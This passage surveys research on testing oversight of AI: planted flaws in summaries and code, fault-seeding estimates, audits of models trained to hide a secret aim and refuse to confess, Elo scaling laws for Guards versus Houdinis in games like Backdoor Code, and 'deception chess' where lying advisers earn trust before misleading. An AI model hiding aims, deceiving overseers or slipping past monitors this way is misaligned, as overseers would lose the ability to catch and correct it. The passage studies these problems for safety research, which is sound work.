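Unlike the stand-ins so far, planted flaws don't require an answer key. Experimenters put an error into a piece of work and see whether a judge finds it. They only have to know about that one error, so the method works even on an answer that nobody could grade as a whole. For example, someone who changes a train's capacity from 900 passengers to 1,900 in an AI's design for a transit system knows that the design contains a mistake, and on which page.

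Natural flaws are errors that a model makes without being asked to. An overseer's real job is to find these, but they are awkward to study in experiments. Somebody has to decide whether each flaw a judge reports is real, and if a judge reports nothing, there may have been nothing to find.

### Summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used planted flaws to test whether a model's criticism helps people. At OpenAI, they trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to point out faults in such summaries. Workers then looked for faults in summaries of long passages. Some also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

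Workers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. But they might have accepted whatever the model suggested, and the researchers had no independent way to tell a good complaint from a bad one. So they also had people write summaries with a flaw meant to be hard to notice. Each writer described the flaw and later checked whether the workers had found it. Workers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. The writers judged 71% of the assisted workers' complaints valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted workers' complaints, so the extra flaws were not mostly false alarms.

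The critiques may have helped less with flaws that nobody had planted. For each misleading summary, assisted workers reported an average of 0.24 valid faults that its writer had not known about, compared with 0.18 for unassisted workers, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with help, workers missed more than half of the planted flaws, although they had the whole passage and no time limit.

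### Inserted bugs and natural ones

Two years later, another OpenAI team planted flaws in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Unlike the critics in Elasky's debates, it writes one review and argues with nobody. Most of its training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to add a subtle bug.
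2. The contractor describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers did not enforce this strictly.)
4. The contractor rates several critiques of the program, including on whether they point out the bug.

For comparison, the researchers collected programs in which ChatGPT had made the mistake itself and a human rater had already pointed it out.

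| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Higher on average | Lower |
| Difficulty for human reviewers | Harder | Easier |
| How often raters preferred a model's critique to a person's | More than 80% | 63% |
| Agreement between raters on which of two critiques is better | Significantly higher | Low, on an unselected sample of badly rated code |

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the programming library involved.

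The critic's advantage was smaller on natural bugs. One version, without the search procedure the researchers later added, sometimes reviewed natural bugs less completely than ordinary ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out kinds of error rare among the inserted bugs. Planted flaws were still useful for training, since critics that learned only from unedited programs did much worse on both sets of bugs.

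Another benefit of planting bugs is that raters agreed more often, as the last row of the table shows. When raters weren't told what was wrong with a program, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. When a bug had been inserted, they had a description of it and could check whether each critique mentioned it. The gain in agreement probably comes more from the description than from the bug being artificial.

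The two sets differ partly because of how the researchers chose them. The inserted bugs had to get past a critic, which made them harder to catch, and a person had already caught each of the natural ones. Neither set shows how well the critic does on natural mistakes that everyone has missed.

Two smaller tests come closer to this. In the first, the researchers ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, and people then reviewed the answers it flagged. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so the critic was finding flaws unlike the ones it had trained on.

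In the second experiment, contractors saw two programs for a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running them. An early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had drawn many solutions from the model to find pairs that people could not easily tell apart, while the critic wrote only one critique of each.

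### Finding the right fault

A judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, and experimenters can detect this only if they know what the flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that record what the flaws are.

| Dataset | Where the flaws came from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA, mostly mathematics and science | GPT-4 altered a step in an expert's solution, and the researchers reviewed the result | 95 questions |
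| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4 drafted an explanation for a wrong answer, and experts usually revised it | 191 questions |
| Python650 | GPT-4 added a bug, and tests confirmed it | 648 programs, half of them flawed |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own mistakes on medical exam questions | 222 reliable questions |
| CELS, covering law, surgery and Lojban | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer, and experts marked every sentence | 452 arguments |

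Recognising that a solution is flawed was easier than finding the flaw. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models tested at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. Scoring only the verdicts would have made these judges look equal.

Even experts often disagree about natural flaws. In the surgery arguments, at least one of the two medical reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, and the other saw nothing wrong with 479 of them (44%). A single clinician reviewing GPT-4's mistaken medical answers identified the recorded fault only 34% of the time. A model identified the planted flaws in TheoremQA 93% of the time, but it had seen both the correct and the altered solution.

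Expectations can also affect what reviewers find. Partway through the medical reviews, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who reviewed all the questions, agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of them before this and 58% after, while the same clinician's agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians hardly changed. People who know that an experimenter has planted flaws may search harder than people reviewing a normally reliable model, so a planted-flaw experiment can overstate how vigilant people are at work.

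### Estimating what the reviewer missed

In the 1970s, software testers planted known bugs in programs to estimate how many real ones remained. An overseer could use the same method to decide how far to trust a review. If a reviewer finds s of the S planted flaws, and also n natural ones, then

estimated number of natural flaws = n / (s / S)

Suppose someone plants 50 flaws in a long AI-written report, and a reviewer finds 40 of them, a detection rate of 80%. The reviewer also finds 24 natural flaws. If the reviewer catches natural flaws at the same rate, the report had 24 / 0.8 = 30 of them, and the reviewer missed 6.

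Two sources of error, chance and false alarms, are fairly easy to handle. With only 50 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 69% and 91% by chance, which puts the total between about 26 and 35. False alarms inflate the estimate. If only 72% of the reviewer's 24 complaints are valid, about the share in Saunders's experiment, 17 are real and the estimate falls to about 22. Checking the complaints would correct this, if someone can tell which are valid.

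The assumption that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones is a bigger problem. If the reviewer catches only 40% of natural flaws, there were 24 / 0.4 = 60 of them, and the reviewer missed 36. The report would still list 40 planted flaws and 24 natural ones, just as it would if the reviewer caught 80% of both kinds. Planting more flaws would not help, because it would only make the 80% catch rate for planted flaws more precise.

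The estimate can also be too high. If contractors worked hard to make the planted flaws subtle, a reviewer might catch 96% of the natural ones, which would mean there were 25 natural flaws and the reviewer missed only one.

### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

Software testing researchers have studied this question for decades, because they often use artificial faults to measure how good a set of tests is. They usually generate these faults automatically by making small changes to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a line. They call the altered programs mutants.

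*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared detection rates for mutants with those for real and handwritten faults. One program, from the European Space Agency, had 38 known real faults. Random sets of 100 tests caught on average 75% of its mutants and 77% of its real faults, so the assumption behind the estimate held almost exactly. Seven smaller programs had faults that people had written by hand and tried to make realistic. In those programs, the tests caught 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the handwritten faults.

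The people who assembled the handwritten faults discarded about 38% of the original proposals as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard. Selection probably explains much of the difference, though only one program had real faults to compare with. Selection also affects a reviewer's detection rate in AI experiments that use subtle flaws. For Python650, Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice. Subtle flaws are useful for testing a reviewer on hard cases, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to how many ordinary errors the reviewer would miss. Andrews and colleagues suggest selecting hard mutants by a precise rule, so that other researchers can at least repeat the selection.

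Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 357 real faults in five open-source programs with mutants, which are small changes made to code on purpose. For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. Better rules for making mutants could have imitated 32 of the remaining 95. The other 63 had no obvious equivalent among small changes to the code. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm, which had to be modified or rewritten.

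Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when they ran the same parts of the program. This supports using planted flaws to compare two oversight methods, and it fits Irving and Askell's hope that comparisons would hold up better than absolute scores. The seeding estimate needs more than a correlation, because the detection rates for planted and real flaws have to be equal.

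Later work is more cautious about individual mutants. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, taking into account why tests failed. Only 10% of the mutants were strongly linked to a real fault, and about half of the faults were strongly linked to at least one mutant. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faulty algorithms. Researchers still use mutants partly because real faults are hard to collect. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), one team could reproduce only 52% of the faults in existing deep-learning datasets.

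### What a person can plant

A planted flaw usually changes one part of work that is otherwise correct, or at least plausible. A wrong algorithm is hard to plant this way because turning a right algorithm into a wrong one takes more than a small change. A natural flaw may affect the whole answer, for example because the model misunderstood the task.

People respond differently to planted flaws and natural ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a beginners' programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task in words, and a model wrote the program. If the program worked, the system secretly swapped it for a version with a small bug. If it failed, usually because the student's description was unclear or wrong, the student saw it unchanged.

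Students edited the code directly more often for planted bugs than for natural failures, where they more often rewrote their instructions. Their next attempt was also more likely to succeed when the bug was planted. The students could see that the program had failed its tests, so the study measures repair, not detection. But it suggests that planted bugs exercise a narrower skill, correcting one wrong line in an otherwise correct program.

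A person who plants a flaw must understand it, so every flaw that people plant is one that at least one person can recognise. McAleese's contractors had to describe each bug, and the description lets other people check whether a critic has found it. A chemist can swap two ingredients in an AI's recipe for a new material, but cannot plant a side reaction that no chemist knows about. A mathematician can reverse an inequality in a machine-written proof too long for anyone to follow, but this tests only whether reviewers notice reversed inequalities.

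Suppose a superhuman model's report contains 24 errors that people could understand and 36 that they could not. Reviewers might find all 24, along with every planted flaw, and conclude that no errors remained. This is the most serious failure of the seeding estimate, and better planted flaws do not fix it as long as people write them.

Planted flaws preserve some of the real difficulty, such as the length of the work and people's tendency to trust fluent writing. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. Reviewers who miss half of the errors a contractor thought of would probably do no better on errors no contractor could understand.

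### Letting models plant the flaws

Models could plant flaws that no person would think of, and McAleese and colleagues suggest training them to do it. Just asking for bugs does not seem to be enough. In *BugPilot* (2025), AI coding agents told to introduce a bug produced repetitive ones that were usually far simpler than real bugs. The researchers got harder bugs by asking agents to add a feature and keeping the cases in which they accidentally broke something. These accidental bugs are close to natural flaws, and the program's existing tests supply the ground truth.

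Another approach, used in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), is to reward one agent for planting bugs that another finds hard to repair. The researchers also reuse the second agent's failed repairs as new bugs, since these resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to write correct code.

Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones even when they look the same. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice and correct errors that a program had inserted into worked solutions. They designed the inserted errors to match the ones such models make. In multiplication problems, a sample of the inserted errors included exact matches for 99% of the natural errors made by one model, Gemma 3 1B. After training, this model recognised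 83% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. The largest drop, from 94% to 8%, was in another model on small Sudoku puzzles.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context. A random error can appear anywhere, but a model makes its own errors at the steps where it is prone to go wrong, and it may also be prone to accept them there. The natural errors in this test came from a copy of the same base model trained without inserted errors. A critic from the same family as the model it reviews could have the same weakness, and testing it with planted errors would not reveal this.

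For work that no program can test, someone must also confirm that the model has planted a real flaw. When GPT-4 altered the solutions for Modified TheoremQA, the researchers found cases where it had not introduced a reasonable error, and four of the altered solutions they kept still reached the right answer. If people have to check each flaw, the experiment is again limited to flaws that people can understand. Experiments on code avoid this limit only for flaws that tests can detect.

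### A flaw in the model itself

Experimenters can also plant a flaw in a model by training it to pursue a hidden aim that they know about and an auditor does not. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. One of them was right 36% of the time when the investigator could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. With this tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, a method inspired by Marks and others (2025). The tool helped much less with models that had learned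 from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all if those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. So an audit's success depends heavily on how the experimenters planted the aim, and nobody knows which method, if either, produces something like an aim that a model acquires by accident.

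## Varying the size of the gap

An experiment with one overseer and one model measures oversight at only one capability gap, and the result can differ at other gaps. For example, most of the gain from debate disappeared when Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with a stronger one. A study with only one of those judges would have found debate very useful or nearly useless, depending on which judge it used.

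The gap to a superhuman model may become wider than any that researchers can create today, so they need to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of this. The trend may differ between tasks, as Burns and colleagues found with language and chess.

### Rating both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two players. The Guard is the overseer, and the Houdini is a model trying to get past it. They rate both on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

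P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 100 points ahead wins 64% of games, and one 400 points ahead wins 91%, or ten games for every loss. A Guard 400 points behind wins 9%.

The researchers played 14 language models against each other as both Guard and Houdini and looked for the ratings that best explained the results. Each model has a separate rating for each role, since a model may be better at catching others than at escaping.

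For general ability they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot replies they prefer. They then fitted a curve with three stages to predict a model's rating in a game, E, from its general rating, g:

- E = E₁ if g is below a threshold g₁, because the model is too weak to play properly.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂. If α is 1.5, for example, 100 points of general rating add 150 points in the game.
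- E = E₂ if g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

All three stages appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose between a fit that included the flat stages and a straight line.

The four oversight games are Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but Guards improved faster. In Wargames and Debate, Guards improved and Houdinis hardly did. The Guard in Debate is the judge, and the Houdinis are the debaters. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards, so oversight would get harder even if both sides gained general ability at the same rate.

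The evidence for Debate is limited because the main result comes from 20 questions about common misconceptions. On 20 yes-or-no reading questions, more capable judges performed barely better than weaker ones.

### Chains of overseers

Developers might avoid a wide gap by crossing it in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They divide the whole gap into n equal steps and multiply the Guard's chances at each step:

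P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates another place to fail. The researchers tried every number of steps from 1 to 20 and kept the best.

In an invented example, the two sides are 1,000 points apart in general rating, and each general point adds one game point for either side. One version of the game favours the Guard, putting it 600 game points ahead of an equally able Houdini. The other version favours neither side.

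| Steps | Success if the Guard has a 600-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 62% | 0.05% |

With one step, the Houdini is 1,000 points more able than the Guard, so the Guard's 600-point advantage leaves it 400 behind. With six steps, each Houdini is only 167 points more able than its Guard, so the Guard is 433 ahead and wins about 92% of the time. The probability that the Guards win all six steps is 62%, and a seventh step would lower it slightly. Without the advantage, splitting the gap only lowers the probability of winning every step. A chain therefore helps only if the overseer has a good chance against a model slightly stronger than itself.

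Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their fitted lines. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimate these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

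The 9.4% figure for Wargames probably has little to do with the gap. Houdinis in that game hardly improved with general ability, so most of their lead must already exist when both players are equally able. A different version of the game could produce a very different figure at the same gap.

Success rates fall further as the gap grows. In a post about the paper, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers put the chance of success near zero for gaps above about 1,000 points, but in the paper, Debate's success rate levels off at about 50%.

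They hope that more realistic games will eventually yield an estimate of the probability of losing control of a superhuman system. They point out that regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as a fatality rate below one in 100,000 flight hours for American aircraft. They also calculate that if each new generation of models brought a 10% chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven generations.

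### What a chain takes for granted

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues concede that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors accumulate or shrink. For example, if the same blind spot causes most failures, a chain that gets through the first step will probably get through the second too, so the product underestimates the chain's chance of success. The product overestimates that chance if each overseer passes on a slight bias that the next one enlarges.

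The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once its Guard has beaten it. The researchers did not test this assumption, because they played only single steps of the games and trained no model on the outcome. After catching a model that cheats, developers would still have to correct it and check that the correction worked, and that check is itself an oversight problem.

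Burns and colleagues trained each model in their chains. This helped on chess, but they conclude that "naive bootstrapping alone will not be enough" for models much smarter than their supervisors.

### Several abilities in one rating

A single rating for general ability is a reasonable summary of how current models differ. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies a similar analysis to a different collection of benchmarks and finds that the main factor accounts for about half. The next factor mostly separates Claude models, which are strong at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics, from the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch's index, also finds that one number predicts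 most scores well, but notes that a model that is better than another at coding may be worse at understanding images.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. A single ability may underlie all the others, or developers may work on every skill separately because customers want models that can do everything, which makes the scores rise together. How to interpret the fitted lines depends on which explanation is right. If a single ability underlies the others, a more capable model should also be a better overseer. If developers improve each skill separately, a more capable model will be a better overseer only if someone has worked on that skill, and the lines mostly reflect what developers had chosen to work on by early 2025.

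Some evidence suggests that overseeing is a skill partly separate from general capability. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found no link between the general capability of nine models and their performance as safety monitors, though a sample that small could reveal only a strong link.

Even within one game, a single rating can mislead. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Elo cannot represent cycles like rock-paper-scissors. Guards and Houdinis could form such cycles if some Guards are good at spotting false claims and others at spotting odd behaviour. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that Elo's predictions can fail even without cycles. Suppose player A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If all three play each other equally often, B gets the highest rating because it beats C so often, and Elo wrongly predicts that B will usually beat A.

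A study can also describe a gap with several numbers. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept a separate rating for each of ten games and asked 15 researchers to score how much each game requires six skills, such as planning or reasoning about what others believe. An oversight study could do the same for its own games. This would matter most with human overseers, because humans and models differ in their strengths far more than models differ from each other. For example, a doctor and a model with the same average score could fail on entirely different cases.

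### Beyond the measured range

The models in Engels and colleagues' experiments ranged from 1103 points on Chatbot Arena, for Llama 3.2 3B, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o. The spread was 274 points, so every estimate at a gap of 400 is for a wider gap than any they tested. In Backdoor Code, the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards, and the 10.0% success rate for overseers at a gap of 400 comes from extending the lines beyond the tested gaps.

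The researchers' own curve gives a reason to expect the lines to bend, since it flattens once a model plays as well as the game allows. The calculation for chains assumes that this flattening never happens, so its estimates are too optimistic if Guards stop improving first and too pessimistic if Houdinis do.

Backdoor Code shows how Houdini performance could level off. Stronger models won more often because more of their attempts met the game's basic requirements, but their valid attempts were no harder to detect. Once nearly every attempt is valid, stronger models can gain little more this way. They might then start producing attempts that are harder to detect, but the fitted line can't be used to predict when or how fast.

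The Elo scale itself makes it risky to extend a fitted line. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that Elo points measure the odds of winning, and that equal steps in those odds need not be equal steps in ability. On Chatbot Arena, these are the odds that people prefer a model's reply, which Engels and colleagues suspect explains some of the irregularities among their weaker models. A relationship that looks straight against Arena ratings could curve against another equally sensible measure. The difference might be small within 274 points, but it would grow over a larger range. Even in chess, Elo predictions have drifted from actual results since 2008, according to an analysis by Sonas discussed in the blog post *should these quantities be linear* (2023).

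*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of model sizes, for another kind of oversight. It uses a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that look deceptive. Trusted reviewers label the flagged answers, a cheap and fallible labeller handles the rest, and the model trains on the labels. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of deceptive answers that the detector missed after training was 34% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion.

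This trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when a model becomes more capable than its overseer. The detector works on the model's own activity, which separates honest from deceptive answers more clearly in larger models, so the overseer improves along with the model, unlike a human reviewer.

The detector also worked much worse when its training data did not match the task. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on the task itself wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest answers from Qwen models, while one trained on a different dataset flagged 43% or more. With a superhuman model, developers could label lies only on questions people can check, so they would probably face this kind of mismatch.

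### Two weak models and two strong ones

The gap between two models below human level may also differ in kind from the gap between a human and a superhuman model. Much of the difference between Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o is basic competence, such as following the rules and keeping track of what has happened. A doctor overseeing a superhuman medical model would already have that competence, so the gap between them would consist of something else.

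The stronger side's mistakes may matter even more. Under Elo, a player 400 points behind is expected to win one game in eleven, and in many games those wins come from the stronger player's mistakes. According to the essay on capability measures, the best chess engines no longer lose to people, mainly because they stopped making clear mistakes. Oversight has often depended on such mistakes. Recchia's participants, for example, corrected GPT-3.5 largely by noticing that it contradicted itself. If a superhuman model makes few mistakes that people can see, their chances of overseeing it successfully could fall faster than the fitted lines predict.

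Some games would limit this advantage. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always force a draw against a superhuman player. Debate is meant to limit the advantage in oversight by giving each debater an equally strong opponent. The flat line for debaters fits that aim, but none of the debaters was superhuman, and the researchers had only instructed them to win. Kenton and colleagues found that training can teach a model tricks it would not use when merely told to win. Engels and colleagues say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not retrain the many proprietary models in their study.

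Finally, these experiments need a way to determine who won each game. Debate used an answer key, Backdoor Code used hidden tests, and Wargames used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the judge. A Houdini far stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash might fool both the judge and the Guard, and the ratings would then count its wins as losses.

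## Tasks on which AI already exceeds people

In a few fields, AI already outperforms people, but people can still check its answers. No human can beat the best chess programs, yet anyone who knows the rules can recognise a checkmate. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician has read. The gap in these fields is real, so experimenters don't have to create one by hiding a text from the judge or choosing a weak judge.

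Experimenters have to hide the result of the check from the overseer, because a mathematician who knows that a computer has accepted a proof has nothing left to judge. To study oversight, they would let the overseer decide first and then score that decision against the check. So far, researchers have mostly compared people's answers with the AI's, which measures the gap but not how well people can oversee an AI despite it.

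### Chess advisers who may be lying

In 2023, a few volunteers tried a game they called deception chess. A weak player, helped by three much stronger advisers, faces a chess program that would normally win. One adviser is honest, and the other two want the player to lose. The player doesn't know which one is honest. The volunteers wanted to learn whether people could use advice from AI systems, some of which might be lying, on a problem they don't understand, such as how to make superhuman AI safe.

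In the first game, the advisers were rated roughly 700 points above the player. The player won, but afterwards was 70% sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had mostly given good advice in the first half of the game to earn trust, and one of them talked the player out of a bad move that the honest adviser had supported. Later the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice as the simplest way to win, and the player refused because it looked suspicious.

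The second player was new to chess and lost. The player got the notation wrong and moved the wrong pawn. Later, with time running out, a liar recommended capturing a rook, and the honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder. The player took the rook and lost the queen on the next move.

The result of a game is a poor measure of oversight, since the first player won even though the adviser they trusted most was lying. A strong chess program is a more precise measure because it can score every move, and the organiser used one to check the advice in the first game. A lost queen is obvious at once, but a move that weakens a position may do no visible damage for twenty moves, or none at all if the opponent fails to exploit it.

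The honest adviser's job got harder as the gap widened. Advisers could discuss only the next move or two with the beginner, so they had to argue from general principles, which a dishonest adviser can do just as well. Omar has the same difficulty with the mathematical proof.

Readers disagreed about whether confusion over notation had spoiled the second game. Some thought it had, because people who oversee AI will at least understand the basics of the problem. Others replied that someone far below the experts will always misunderstand something basic, and a good adviser has to notice and correct it. One suggestion was to ask about single positions where strong players agree on the best move. This would be quicker than a full game, and the player couldn't tell who was honest from how earlier advice had turned out.

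Two games are far too few to show how often liars would succeed, and the organiser never arranged a third. The advisers were also amateurs, so their advantage over the player was still only a stand-in for the gap between people and superhuman AI. Chess programs could replace the amateurs, but an ordinary program recommends the best move it can find and gives no reasons. The experimenters would need a program that looks for bad moves that people find convincing.

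### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The GPT-4 models that Burns and colleagues tested on chess puzzles had been trained on records of human games. AlphaZero learned chess, like Go, by playing against itself, so its ability did not come from copying people. Experiments with language models mostly lack this feature of the real gap between people and superhuman AI.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in the program that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. They found the ideas in three steps:

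1. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations from a position. The researchers took the one it preferred and some worse ones, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred one. In symbols, v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activity in the preferred and the worse continuation. They treated the simplest v that met this condition as a concept.
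2. They kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not mastered and could learn from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They dropped the 27.1% that AlphaZero's patterns did not consistently reconstruct better.

Each grandmaster then solved a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words.

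| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. One of the puzzles shows what they were missing. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The resulting position differed only in that Black's pawn stood one square further forward, but this weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

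One of the best chess players in the world chose the wrong move even though all the relevant information was on the board. Once shown AlphaZero's continuation, a grandmaster could follow it. So some superhuman reasoning is hard to find but possible to check, at least for the best human experts.

However, the study tested learning, and its scoring method would not work as a test of oversight. The researchers counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it, so the scores measure agreement with the model. If AlphaZero had misjudged a position, a grandmaster who learned to copy the mistake would have gained a point. An overseer also has to notice when the model is wrong. Another chess program could have scored the moves independently.

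Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although they think players at this level do so anyway. A comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson would have helped settle this, but it would be hard to recruit because there are few world champions.

Other models may be harder to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which account for the model's stronger play. If this is typical, the parts of a model that make it better than people may also be the hardest to explain to them.

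### Guessing who wrote a blog post

Language models can also outperform people. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) chose a task on which they call models strongly superhuman. They showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man wrote. The annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. A Llama model reached 80.5% with the true labels.

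The researchers wanted to bring out this ability without using any labels, human or true. Their method starts with a few random labels and then goes through the examples, changing labels to raise this score:

U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. For example, it is a contradiction to label post A as more likely than post B to be by a man and also label post B as more likely than post A. The method assumes that labels will predict one another if they follow a single concept the model understands. Training on the resulting labels gave 79.7% accuracy. The PGR is about 0.96, with the annotators' 60% as the floor and 80.5% as the ceiling, but the floor could be off by nearly ten points either way because it was measured on only 100 pairs.

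The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the experimenters had an answer key from outside the text and could see every mistake at once. Without it, they could not have been sure that the method had found the right concept. Wen and colleagues demonstrate this danger by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, while prompting the model only to pick the better poem. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun had nothing to do with how the model judged poems. Similarly, a method could sort blog posts by the writer's age instead of gender and produce labels that agreed with each other perfectly.

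The researchers had no such key when they used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They instead scored the assistant with a reward model that Anthropic used in production. On average, the assistant matched one trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The score measures how much the reward model approved of the answers, so mistakes that both the assistant and the reward model miss would not lower it.

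The gap in the blog task was measured against five annotators, who don't represent the best people can do. Specialists in writing style might have scored higher. The task is also poorly suited to testing debate, because the model's advantage probably comes from many weak clues, with no chain of reasoning for a judge to follow or a critic to attack. A person who sees the model's guess can do little except accept it.

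### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes them as progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and people cannot read proofs nearly that fast.

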